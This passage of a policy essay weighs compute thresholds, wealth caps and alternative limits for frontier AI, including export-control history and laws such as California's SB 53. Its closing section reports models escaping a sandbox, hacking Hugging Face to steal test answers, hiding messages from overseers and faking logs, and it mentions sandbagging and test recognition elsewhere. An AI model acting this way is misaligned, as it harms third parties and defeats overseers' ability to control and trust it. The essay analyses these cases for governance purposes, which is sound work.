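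The share of its wealth that the actor diverts to the run, s, affects the timing far more than ordinary growth does. Raising s from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent lets the actor afford the run 19 months earlier, about sixteen times the effect of freezing growth. Confiscating half of the actor's wealth would delay the run by only about six months. Monitoring what rivals spend their money on is therefore likely to be much more useful than making them poorer.

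These results depend on the assumption that methods keep improving. Suppose the enforcer manages to stop research that would make training more efficient, as Barnett recommends. Growth then makes up a larger part of what remains, as this table shows for an actor that starts with a thousandth of the money it needs:

| Growth in wealth per year | Years to afford the run if efficiency triples each year | Years if efficiency stays the same |
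|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 21.9 |
| 3 per cent | 4.8 | 20.1 |
| 30 per cent | 4.1 | 12.0 |
| 100 per cent | 3.3 | 6.9 |

Once research has stopped, freezing growth of 3 per cent adds almost two years, and freezing growth of 30 per cent adds ten. This is a better argument for a general cap than the first calculation suggests, but it applies only to an enforcer that has already stopped research, which is much harder. At ordinary growth rates, stopping the gains in efficiency adds about 15 years, and freezing growth then adds two more.

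An advocate of a general cap could also object that the model treats the three rates as independent. A richer world pays for more chip factories and researchers, so freezing growth might slow the other two. That is plausible over decades, but researchers don't need much compute to find better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates the compute needed to discover a list of past improvements. Capping researchers at either the compute used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, or eight H100 GPUs would still have allowed about half of them. If such severe limits leave half the discoveries possible, a modest reduction in national income would probably leave most of them possible.

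### Explosive growth

Growth matters more if AI and robots make economies grow much faster than they ever have. In a summary of a podcast episode about Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox describe a scenario in which output is growing by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33. Governments then cap growth at one doubling a year by issuing a limited number of tradable permits for compute. No other proposal here comes as close to a general cap on growth, although the cap is far above any rate a large economy has achieved. The plan is not intended to hold people back. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor.

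In the simple model, freezing growth of 100 per cent a year would delay the forbidden run by about half, even with efficiency tripling. The model is also less reliable at such speeds, because a rival with a vast workforce of robots could make its own chips. Forethought makes this point about Plan A, under which the other side would respond to cheating by destroying the cheater's data centres. Robots could quickly build new chip factories to supply new data centres, so the other side would have to destroy the factories and robots too, which Forethought estimates would mean destroying most of the physical economy. In this case, general industrial capacity does shorten breakout time, and limiting chips becomes harder to separate from limiting wealth.

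Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* mostly defends Plan A, but notes that rapid growth might let one actor collect a dangerous amount of ordinary consumer hardware without anyone noticing. If production looked likely to reach about twice its current level, possible responses under Plan A would be tradable permits for consumer chips or a redesign that made the chips useless for training AI.

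An enforcer might also lose its position without anyone crossing a threshold. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers economies that grow faster as they get larger, so that output after t years is Y0 ÷ (1 − kY0t), where Y0 is the starting output and k is a constant. Suppose one country starts with an output of 1 and another with 0.8. By the time the first has grown tenfold, the second has reached about 2.9, so the first country's output has gone from 1.25 times the second's to 3.5 times. The article calls this simple version unrealistic in many respects. A RAND report uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead in AI that reinforces itself until rivals can't catch up. An enforcer that feared this kind of defeat would have a reason, unrelated to training runs, to limit growth. It could also respond by growing faster itself, without taking anything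 from its rivals.

### What nuclear agreements have limited

Both sides can cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, but the treaty explicitly protects their right to peaceful nuclear energy and does not cap how many reactors they may build or how much uranium they may enrich. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) uses it as a model for a treaty on advanced chips. Article III of the nuclear treaty allows exports of nuclear material only to countries that accept international inspections, and Belfield would similarly let countries import large numbers of the best chips only if they met international safety standards.

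The treaty allows some very short breakout times. Japan legally owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, enough for thousands of bombs, although most of it is stored in Britain and France. Other governments mostly accept this because they trust Japan and because inspectors track the material. They did not trust Iran, so in 2015 six powers and the European Union negotiated a much more detailed agreement with it.

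The Iran deal set a threshold and also limited Iran's capacity to cross it. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, which is suitable for power stations, while a bomb typically needs about 90 per cent. But enriching natural uranium to 3.67 per cent takes roughly two-thirds of the work of enriching it to 90, so a country with a large legal stock and enough centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, can get to 90 quickly. The deal therefore limited the stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kg, well short of what one bomb would need. It also cut the number of installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, of which only 5,060 were allowed to enrich uranium. The Obama administration estimated that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb from two or three months to at least a year.

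The Iran nuclear deal is a good precedent for limiting computing capacity as well as training runs, but a poor one for limiting wealth, because the other parties lifted sanctions in return for the nuclear limits and allowed Iran's economy to grow. Critics in the United States and Israel objected that Iran would spend the money on missiles and armed groups, and that the main limits would expire after ten or fifteen years.

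President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, which pushed Iran into recession. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60 per cent by 2021. By 2024 American officials estimated its breakout time at one or two weeks. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites in June 2025. United Nations sanctions returned that September, and in October Iran declared that the deal's restrictions no longer applied.

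Iran was poorer after 2018 but much closer to a bomb. This isn't a clean test of a wealth cap, since Iran expanded its programme partly in retaliation for the sanctions. North Korea is a clearer case. It is one of the poorest countries in the world, but it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 because its government was willing to divert a large share of its limited resources.

Chips differ from uranium in ways that affect how well a similar cap would work. Belfield argues that the best chips are hard to stockpile because newer ones soon make them obsolete. Obsolescence matters less to a rival trying to reach a fixed threshold than to a company competing at the frontier, because an old chip can still do the same number of operations. The Iran deal also had to account for improving technology. It allowed Iran to enrich uranium only with its oldest type of centrifuge and restricted research on better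 ones, which could have done far more work with the same number of machines. If a treaty froze the number of chips but let algorithmic efficiency triple every year, a breakout time of twelve months would fall to four within a year.

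## The case for thresholds that move or measure something other than compute

A fixed limit on training compute could fail even if there is no need to cap wealth or the total number of chips. People who hold this third view want to fix the threshold. Some would lower it as methods improve. Others would instead measure what a model can do, how much its developer spends, or how much of the developer's computing goes into building better AI. Most of them are thinking of laws for companies, and a measure that works there may not work for a global enforcer trying to stop an AI system from being built.

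### Hooker's critique of compute thresholds

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker set out most of the objections behind this view. She calls the thresholds in American and European rules "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", mainly because developers can increasingly make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. They can clean up the training data or use distillation, which trains a small model on text generated by a larger one. They can also use more inference compute, the computation needed to run a finished model, for instance by generating several answers and picking the best. Hooker reports that the best average score on one public leaderboard among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years.

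Some of her examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because they compare models by size rather than training compute. Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. But Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so by the usual formula Llama took about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold reduction in compute between models released seven months apart is still a serious problem for a fixed limit.

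Hooker also doubts that anyone knows where to set a compute threshold, because scaling laws are poor at predicting particular abilities. Coding is an exception, having improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute. That helps regulators concerned about cyberattacks, but not pathogens. Vague counting rules also make thresholds easier to evade. Under President Biden's order, a developer could have avoided the lower threshold for biological models by keeping biological data just under half of the training data.

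The best evidence for Hooker came two months after her essay, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that the far smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP. Such models also do better on many tasks when they have more time to think, which a count of training operations doesn't measure. Refinement after the main training run had meanwhile grown from about 1 per cent of a model's training compute to an estimated 10 to 20 per cent, which weakens Heim and Koessler's reason for leaving it out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists inference, distillation and refinement as gaps in compute thresholds. But according to the *Inference Scaling and AI Governance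 Technical Report*, developers might use the extra inference mostly inside training, which could make large training runs more valuable again.

Other evidence is less favourable to her argument. In 2024 she complained that no model in use had reached 10^26 FLOP, so the American threshold seemed to have no practical effect. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, passed it in February 2025. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of about 30 notable models above that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Developers probably wouldn't pay for such large training runs if compute no longer mattered.

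*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* explains how small models can improve quickly while large training runs remain worthwhile. As training gets cheaper, more actors can reach a given capability, but the biggest spenders also get more for their money and may still reach new capabilities first. A regulator concerned mostly with the most capable models can therefore keep using compute to identify them. Compute is less useful to a global enforcer, because a dangerous capability is just as dangerous when the tenth or hundredth actor reaches it.

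Defenders of compute thresholds accept many of these limitations. Heim and Koessler call the argument over whether capability thresholds are better "misguided", since regulators can use both. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute thresholds as the best available tool for keeping the burden of regulation small.

Hooker's own remedy is for regulators to rank models each year on an index of several risk measures and examine the top 5 to 10 per cent. The threshold would adjust automatically, which she compares to the European Union's poverty line, set at 60 per cent of median income so that it rises with wages. This is a sensible way to choose which models to inspect, but not which to forbid. If developers release 200 models a year, the top 5 per cent is always ten models, whether all 200 are harmless or all are dangerous. Under a ban based on this ranking,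 a rival could reach any capability as long as enough others did too.

### A ceiling that comes down

A compute threshold used to enforce a ban has to fall over time. In March 2023 an open letter asked for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in TIME magazine that the ban on large training runs should be worldwide and indefinite (*The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough*, 2023). He wanted governments to cap training compute and "move it downward over the coming years" as algorithms became more efficient. He would allow no exceptions for governments or armies. He could imagine exempting models trained only on biology, but would drop that idea at once if it complicated matters.

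Such a ceiling amounts to a fixed limit on what Heim and Koessler call effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for the efficiency of the methods used. They consider it a highly promising metric. It is harder to measure than a plain count of operations, because the enforcer has to know how efficient the best methods are, including any that a rival keeps secret. The adjustment also lags behind improvements in efficiency. If efficiency triples each year and an agency revises the ceiling annually, a training run just before the revision can achieve as much as a run three times larger could have a year earlier, so the ceiling needs at least a threefold margin.

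Lowering the compute ceiling may also speed up the efficiency research that makes lowering it necessary. In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, the policy analyst Dean Ball observes that a threshold gives large developers a reason to use less compute, which developers short of chips already have. If both groups keep finding ways to use less, the ceiling will eventually fall to a level that ordinary computers can reach.

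Yudkowsky's plan, though, was always partly a general cap on computing capacity, since he would shut down every large cluster of AI chips and track every chip sold. He would also be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* quotes his article at length on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one reader noted that Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected one in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Another replied that in both cases a nuclear power was attacking a country without nuclear weapons.

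### Tested capabilities and red lines

A capability threshold applies to what a model can do, however much compute its training took.

The best-known campaign of this kind, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, began at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. It asks governments to agree on enforceable international prohibitions by the end of 2026. Some of the organisers' examples restrict how people use AI, such as a ban on letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons. Others restrict what AI systems do, such as a ban on the uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. The campaign doesn't endorse any specific red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. That probably made it easier to sign, but it gives an enforcer nothing to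 measure. A ban on certain uses would also do little to protect an enforcer's position, because a rival could train the world's most powerful model without using it in a forbidden way.

Governments do not seem close to an agreement. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, repeated the demand in September 2026 (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Later that month, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected outright any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). On 24 November, the Secretary-General was still urging nations to establish safeguards within a year, a timetable that runs well past the campaign's deadline (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

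Even if people agreed on a capability threshold, it would work better as a rule for releasing models than as a ban on training, because inspectors need a model to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous properties will probably emerge during training, when they are also hardest to measure. The United States already restricts releases in practice. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), writes that the Trump administration regularly prevents them "based on unspecified criteria". In Kaplow's terms, this is a standard rather than a rule, and developers can't know in advance whether a model will pass.

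If a training ban relies on a test given after training, a rival whose model fails already has the model and can use it in secret. An enforcer could test the model at intervals during training and stop the run when it came near the line, but that would require inspectors inside every large developer, and it would fail if the ability appeared suddenly between tests. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, by a group of scientists, would require developers to show that their systems won't cross a line, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A proof would solve the timing problem if a developer could supply one before training.

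The tests can also be manipulated. Some models can now recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave differently. Developers can train a model to underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) argues that auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on the tasks in question, and by using AI to search the company's records for signs that it was trained to underperform. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that developers who face legal duties when they find a dangerous capability will stop looking for one. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* reports that over two years each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments.

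AI Futures Project would eventually limit risk itself. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible catastrophe, and the government might require that chance to stay below, for example, 1 per cent a month. With three companies at that limit, the total risk would pass 40 per cent after about 17 months, and AI Futures Project calls the threshold "enormously high". In its example, however, the risk at full speed is 75 per cent. Unlike a compute limit, a risk limit would reward a developer for choosing a safer but less efficient design. But a risk limit depends on the assessors' judgement. Companies would press them for lower estimates, and a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

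### What the developer spends

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI with finance rather than with drugs. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the whole bank because its products can become dangerous overnight if its procedures fail. Similarly, an AI company can leak a valuable algorithm or hire a saboteur, and no rule about the size of a training run would cover either.

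A spending threshold also avoids some awkward questions about which models count. Suppose a model above a compute threshold discovers a much more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. Lawmakers with a compute threshold have to decide whether the new model counts. They face the same question about a system in which dozens of small models work together. With a spending threshold, the law covers the developer in both cases, however the models are counted.

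A company could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that attempts would be easy to spot when only five to ten American firms are at the frontier. The idea has some support. California's AI law reserves its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue, and Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering an industry body whose rules would bind every frontier developer.

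This approach uses money as a criterion again, but only to choose whom to regulate. A company above $1 billion can keep growing, but it takes on the duties. In the simple model of a forbidden project, the share of its wealth that an actor diverts matters much more than how fast that wealth grows. Research spending is a reasonable measure of what the actor diverts. Revenue is less useful to a global enforcer because a secret government laboratory doesn't have any.

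But a spending threshold would leave gaps. A run of 10^27 FLOP cost about $700 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, and now costs a little over $300 million if computing has kept getting cheaper at the rate they cite. Developers also pay for staff and experiments, but a rival that copied other people's methods might exceed Aguirre's proposed cap while spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach may be inadequate once dangerous capabilities spread to developers well behind the frontier, and write that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate those developers.

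### The share of compute that goes into better AI

Some of the newest proposals limit how AI companies divide up their computing. AI Futures Project suggests that at least 70 per cent should serve customers and 25 per cent should go to safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making AI more capable. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with a few exceptions. A regulator can hardly tell safety research from other AI research, but publication would discourage companies from using the safety share to improve their models, because they would bear the full cost of work that their competitors could also use.

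*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how to check such a limit. Each company logs every job on its chips, with details such as who ran it and which code or model it used. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and AI and staff sort the jobs by whether they could make AI more capable. The company then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of some randomly chosen projects it classed as harmless. An outside auditor verifies the result. In the paper's example, the share of compute used to improve AI falls from 66 to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent serves customers.

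Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen say that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of all a company's compute, a developer with a limit of 20 per cent could be using 26 per cent, and one with a limit of 5 per cent could be using more than twice its allowance. They also concede that it is hard to define which work improves capabilities, so they would count any work that has a positive effect on them, even if it also makes AI safer.

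A limit on the share of computing power used for research lets AI companies keep their customers and revenue, so it interferes less with the economy than most alternatives. But the amount of research can still grow as a company adds chips. Cutting the share from 66 to 20 per cent reduces research by a factor of 3.3. If the company's stock of chips doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, research returns to its old level after about ten months. The enforcer would have to keep reducing the share or impose a general cap by limiting the total.

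The other chips also remain available for a breakout. A company with a million H100s would need almost five months for a run of 10^27 FLOP if it kept to 20 per cent of them, but one month if it broke the rule and used them all. AI Futures Project acknowledges that this matters more under an international agreement, which could last for years.

### A cap on recursive self-improvement

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California questioned whether the law should look at the cost and number of computations or at a system's actual risks, according to Transformer. Two years later, his administration recommended letting the state cap a particular activity, the development and use of recursive self-improvement. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes this as an AI model designing its own successor without human input.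 Under the recommendations, the state could also order a dangerous model to shut down and would require independent testing throughout training. None of the recommendations is law yet.

AI that builds better AI without human input is a promising step to cap for anyone who thinks p, a rival's chance of winning, jumps at one particular step, because it could let one actor pull far ahead in a short time. The cap would also apply to a small developer with very efficient methods, which a compute threshold might miss. But "without human input" is a weak test, because a developer could pay one person to approve each new design. A useful cap would have to specify how much of the work AI may do, and somebody would have to measure that share.

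AI Futures Project suggests a simpler rule, under which companies could use AI for AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. A date is easier to verify than a degree of autonomy. The rule also becomes more restrictive as progress speeds up, because a nine-month-old model is almost as good as the newest one when progress is slow, but far behind it when progress is fast. People who don't expect AI to improve itself rapidly might accept the rule, since it will hold companies back very little if they are right.

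Auditors would still have to decide what counts as AI research. An assistant that fixes a bug in the training software is arguably helping to build its successor. Such work is also much harder to detect from outside than a large training run. An inspector can count the chips in a building and estimate their computing capacity, but would have to read the logs to find out whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design a new model.

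## What happened to compute thresholds written into law

Lawmakers have mostly regulated computing power instead of using these alternatives. The United States has done so since the early 1990s, when it limited the speed of the computers that American companies could export. It later set similar limits for AI chips, and since 2023 several governments have imposed legal duties based on the compute used to train a model. Within a few years, governments had raised or repealed most of these thresholds, or companies had designed products around them.

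### Export limits on whole computers

During the Cold War the United States and its allies restricted sales of powerful computers to communist countries because these machines help to design weapons and break codes. From 1991 officials rated each computer in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), calculated from its design. The American government at first defined a supercomputer as anything above 195 MTOPS, but by 1994 it had raised the threshold to 1,500.

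In October 1995 President Clinton announced a new system that sorted countries into four groups. The third group contained about fifty countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. A company could sell them slower machines freely, but needed a licence for faster ones, and the government could refuse it. The limit for this group then changed five times in six years:

| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
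|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold, doubling about every sixteen months on average, but all five increases came within thirty months, after almost four years without change. In 1997 Congress had required exporters to notify the government before shipping any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to the third group. It had also slowed revision of that figure by making the President wait 180 days after telling Congress before he could raise it. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

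By then ordinary computers had become fast enough to fall under a limit meant for supercomputers. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4, a desktop machine for designers and home users, by boasting that the American government classed it as a weapon.

The limit was also failing to stop rivals from assembling supercomputers. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which investigates for Congress, concluded that the whole system was ineffective. The controls applied to each computer separately and did not account for clustering, in which a buyer links many slower machines to work on one problem. A hypothetical buyer in August 2000 could have imported eight computers of 25,000 MTOPS each without a licence. Linked, they would have had a nominal 200,000 MTOPS, seven times the limit, though communication between the machines would have reduced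 their actual speed.

A count of training compute avoids this weakness. Eight linked machines perform about eight times as many operations as one, and a legal threshold based on the total operations in a training run covers all eight machines. An inspector still has to find the machines, but their owner can't argue that each is legal on its own.

*Building on the Basics*, a 1995 study of the controls by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, had argued that an export limit is defensible only between two bounds. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computers that are too widely available for governments to control. The upper bound is the lowest speed that an important military use requires. A limit below the lower bound can't be enforced, and a limit above the upper bound allows the export of computers fast enough for that use. If the lower bound rises past the upper one, no limit will work.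 For some purposes that had already happened, since American scientists had designed much of their nuclear arsenal on computers slower than a late-1990s desktop.

The government replaced MTOPS with a different measure of speed in 2006. This history is discouraging for anyone who wants a fixed number to last, but we can't infer from it how a ban on large training runs would fare. The controls covered goods that millions of harmless buyers wanted, and their lower bound rose because consumers bought faster computers every year, whereas few people have an everyday use for a training run of 10^27 FLOP.

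### Chips built to fit the rules

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China. The rule covered only chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Officials evidently set both thresholds just low enough to cover Nvidia's A100, which exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second and performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992.

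The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could still export chips that met just one. Within about a month it announced the A800, which had the same processing speed as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. For its next chip, the H100, Nvidia cut the connection speed from 900 gigabytes per second to 400 and sold the result in China as the H800. Exporting the H800 was legal even though its processing score was about 15,800, more than three times the rule's threshold.

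The slower connections made large training runs less convenient but did not prevent them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual formula its main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and V3 did better than Llama on most of the tests DeepSeek reported.

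The government revised the rule in October 2023. It dropped the condition about connections but kept the processing score, so the rule now covered the A800 and H800. It also added a test of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, so that a company couldn't avoid the rule by selling several small chips in place of one large one. Weaker restrictions now began at a score of 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. It was much slower than an H100 at training but had faster memory, which made it good at running finished models.

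Nvidia took about a month to announce a way around the first rule, and the government took a year to close the gap. A global enforcer could act faster if one official were able to change the number overnight, but engineers who knew exactly where the threshold was could still optimise everything it didn't limit. This applies to any published threshold. For one on training compute, the equivalent of the H20 is a model that gets as much capability as possible out of 9.9 × 10^26 operations.

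Later changes depended more on political will than on measurement. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence even for the H20, then agreed that summer to grant licences in return for a share of Nvidia's revenue. In December 2025 the President said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, even though its processing score, the same as the H100's, was far above the threshold.

None of these rules limited how many permitted chips a country could buy, but what became known as the AI diffusion rule would have. The Biden administration published it in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule would have let close allies import advanced chips freely and kept countries such as China barred. Most other countries would have been limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s each through 2027, not counting chips for approved companies and small orders. This is the nearest any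 government has come to a general cap on computing capacity. The new administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying, so the cap was never tested.

### The thresholds on training compute

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first American measure to count the compute used in training. It required companies to tell the government about any model they trained, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. It also required anyone with a computing cluster in one data centre to report it if it could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and its machines were linked faster than 100 gigabits per second. Within a year officials proposed tripling the connection speed threshold, because ordinary data centres were already using such fast connections.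 President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months after it was issued. Grok 3, the first model widely reported to exceed 10^26 operations, came out the following month.

Six measures have put a number on training compute:

| Measure | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans and test results to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Secretary of Commerce |
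| US AI diffusion rule | 10^26 FLOP | Obtain a licence before exporting an unpublished model | The administration dropped it in May 2025 | Department of Commerce |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement a year later | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; fuller duties with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
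| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 | Legislature |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Similar to California's, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Legislature |

All of these compute thresholds trigger legal requirements rather than ban training. The diffusion rule's licence requirement came closest to a ban, but it applied to exports, and a company could still have trained any model domestically.

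The European threshold is the easiest to revise. The Commission can change it without a new law unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It can also place a model under the stricter duties even if its training compute was below 10^25 FLOP. A company has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will exceed the threshold. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines that settled some of the questions about counting. A model that generates text, speech, images or video normally counts as general-purpose, and so falls under the Act's basic duties, if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. Someone who modifies another company's model becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, so a company that adapted a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP could use almost 10^25 more without taking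 on the original developer's duties.

Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the EU's compute threshold by mid-2025. The threshold has not changed since negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, when GPT-4 was one of the very few models above it.

California deliberately chose a slower way to revise its threshold. The California Legislature's text of SB 1047, the vetoed 2024 bill, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year. The first versions of SB 53 gave a similar power to the Attorney General, but the bill's authors removed it to meet opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Under the final law, the Department of Technology must review the definitions by January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes, and the threshold stays at 10^26 until the legislature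 passes another bill.

The same round of amendments raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits. It also excluded any model below the compute threshold. The final law has two levels. A developer that passes the 10^26 compute threshold but has revenue of $500 million or less must publish a basic report on each new model and notify the state of critical incidents. One that also has more than $500 million in revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

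*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on putting the law into practice, presents the law as a way to gather evidence. Regulators risk locking in bad rules if they act early and may act too late if they wait, so the state first makes companies disclose what they know. The report counts the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape the results for years. If the threshold leaves out the wrong models, the state won't receive the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

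### The Hugging Face intrusion

The first serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the internet. The models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the system that separated the sandbox from the internet. They worked out that the answers to OpenAI's test might be stored at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into its servers to get them. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

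KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, though no law required it to. At the hearing in August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

"Threshold" could mean two things here. The models might have been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, so the law didn't cover them. Or the law might have covered them, but the harm they caused didn't meet its definition of a critical safety incident.

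The state's explanation appears to rest on how the law defines an incident. The official was talking about the requirement to report critical incidents, and a spokesperson for his office told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover all security breaches at AI companies. Neither statement depends on how much compute the models had used.

The wording of the law supports that reading. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) goes through the law's four kinds of critical incident. Theft of a model, tampering with it, or loss of control of it counts only if it leads to death or injury. A third category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The intrusion injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

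The fourth category does not require actual harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and thereby shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the first two conditions were arguably met. The models had broken out of their confinement to cheat on a test, although it was unclear whether they had tried to hide it. The test was meant to measure hacking in a sandbox, not attacks on real companies. The third condition looked hardest to satisfy, since almost any gain in capability increases the risk somewhat, and this incident was far from mass casualties.

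They wrote in July, when less was known. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated with OpenAI's permission and reported in late August that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. These findings strengthen the case that the models used deception, but they don't settle whether the models had shown a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same four categories, so a similar incident might go unreported there too.

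The gap was partly the legislature's choice. One of the September 2025 amendments listed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection limited certain kinds of critical incident to those that result in harm. If loss of control had remained reportable without an injury, the intrusion would very probably have been reportable, provided that the law covered the models.

The compute threshold matters to that proviso because SB 53 requires reports only about frontier models and merely encourages them about models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model. If both were below the threshold, a wider definition of harm would not have been enough to make a report mandatory. But the law's definition of an incident excluded the case whatever the models' compute, so lowering the threshold, even to zero, would not have changed the official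 answer.

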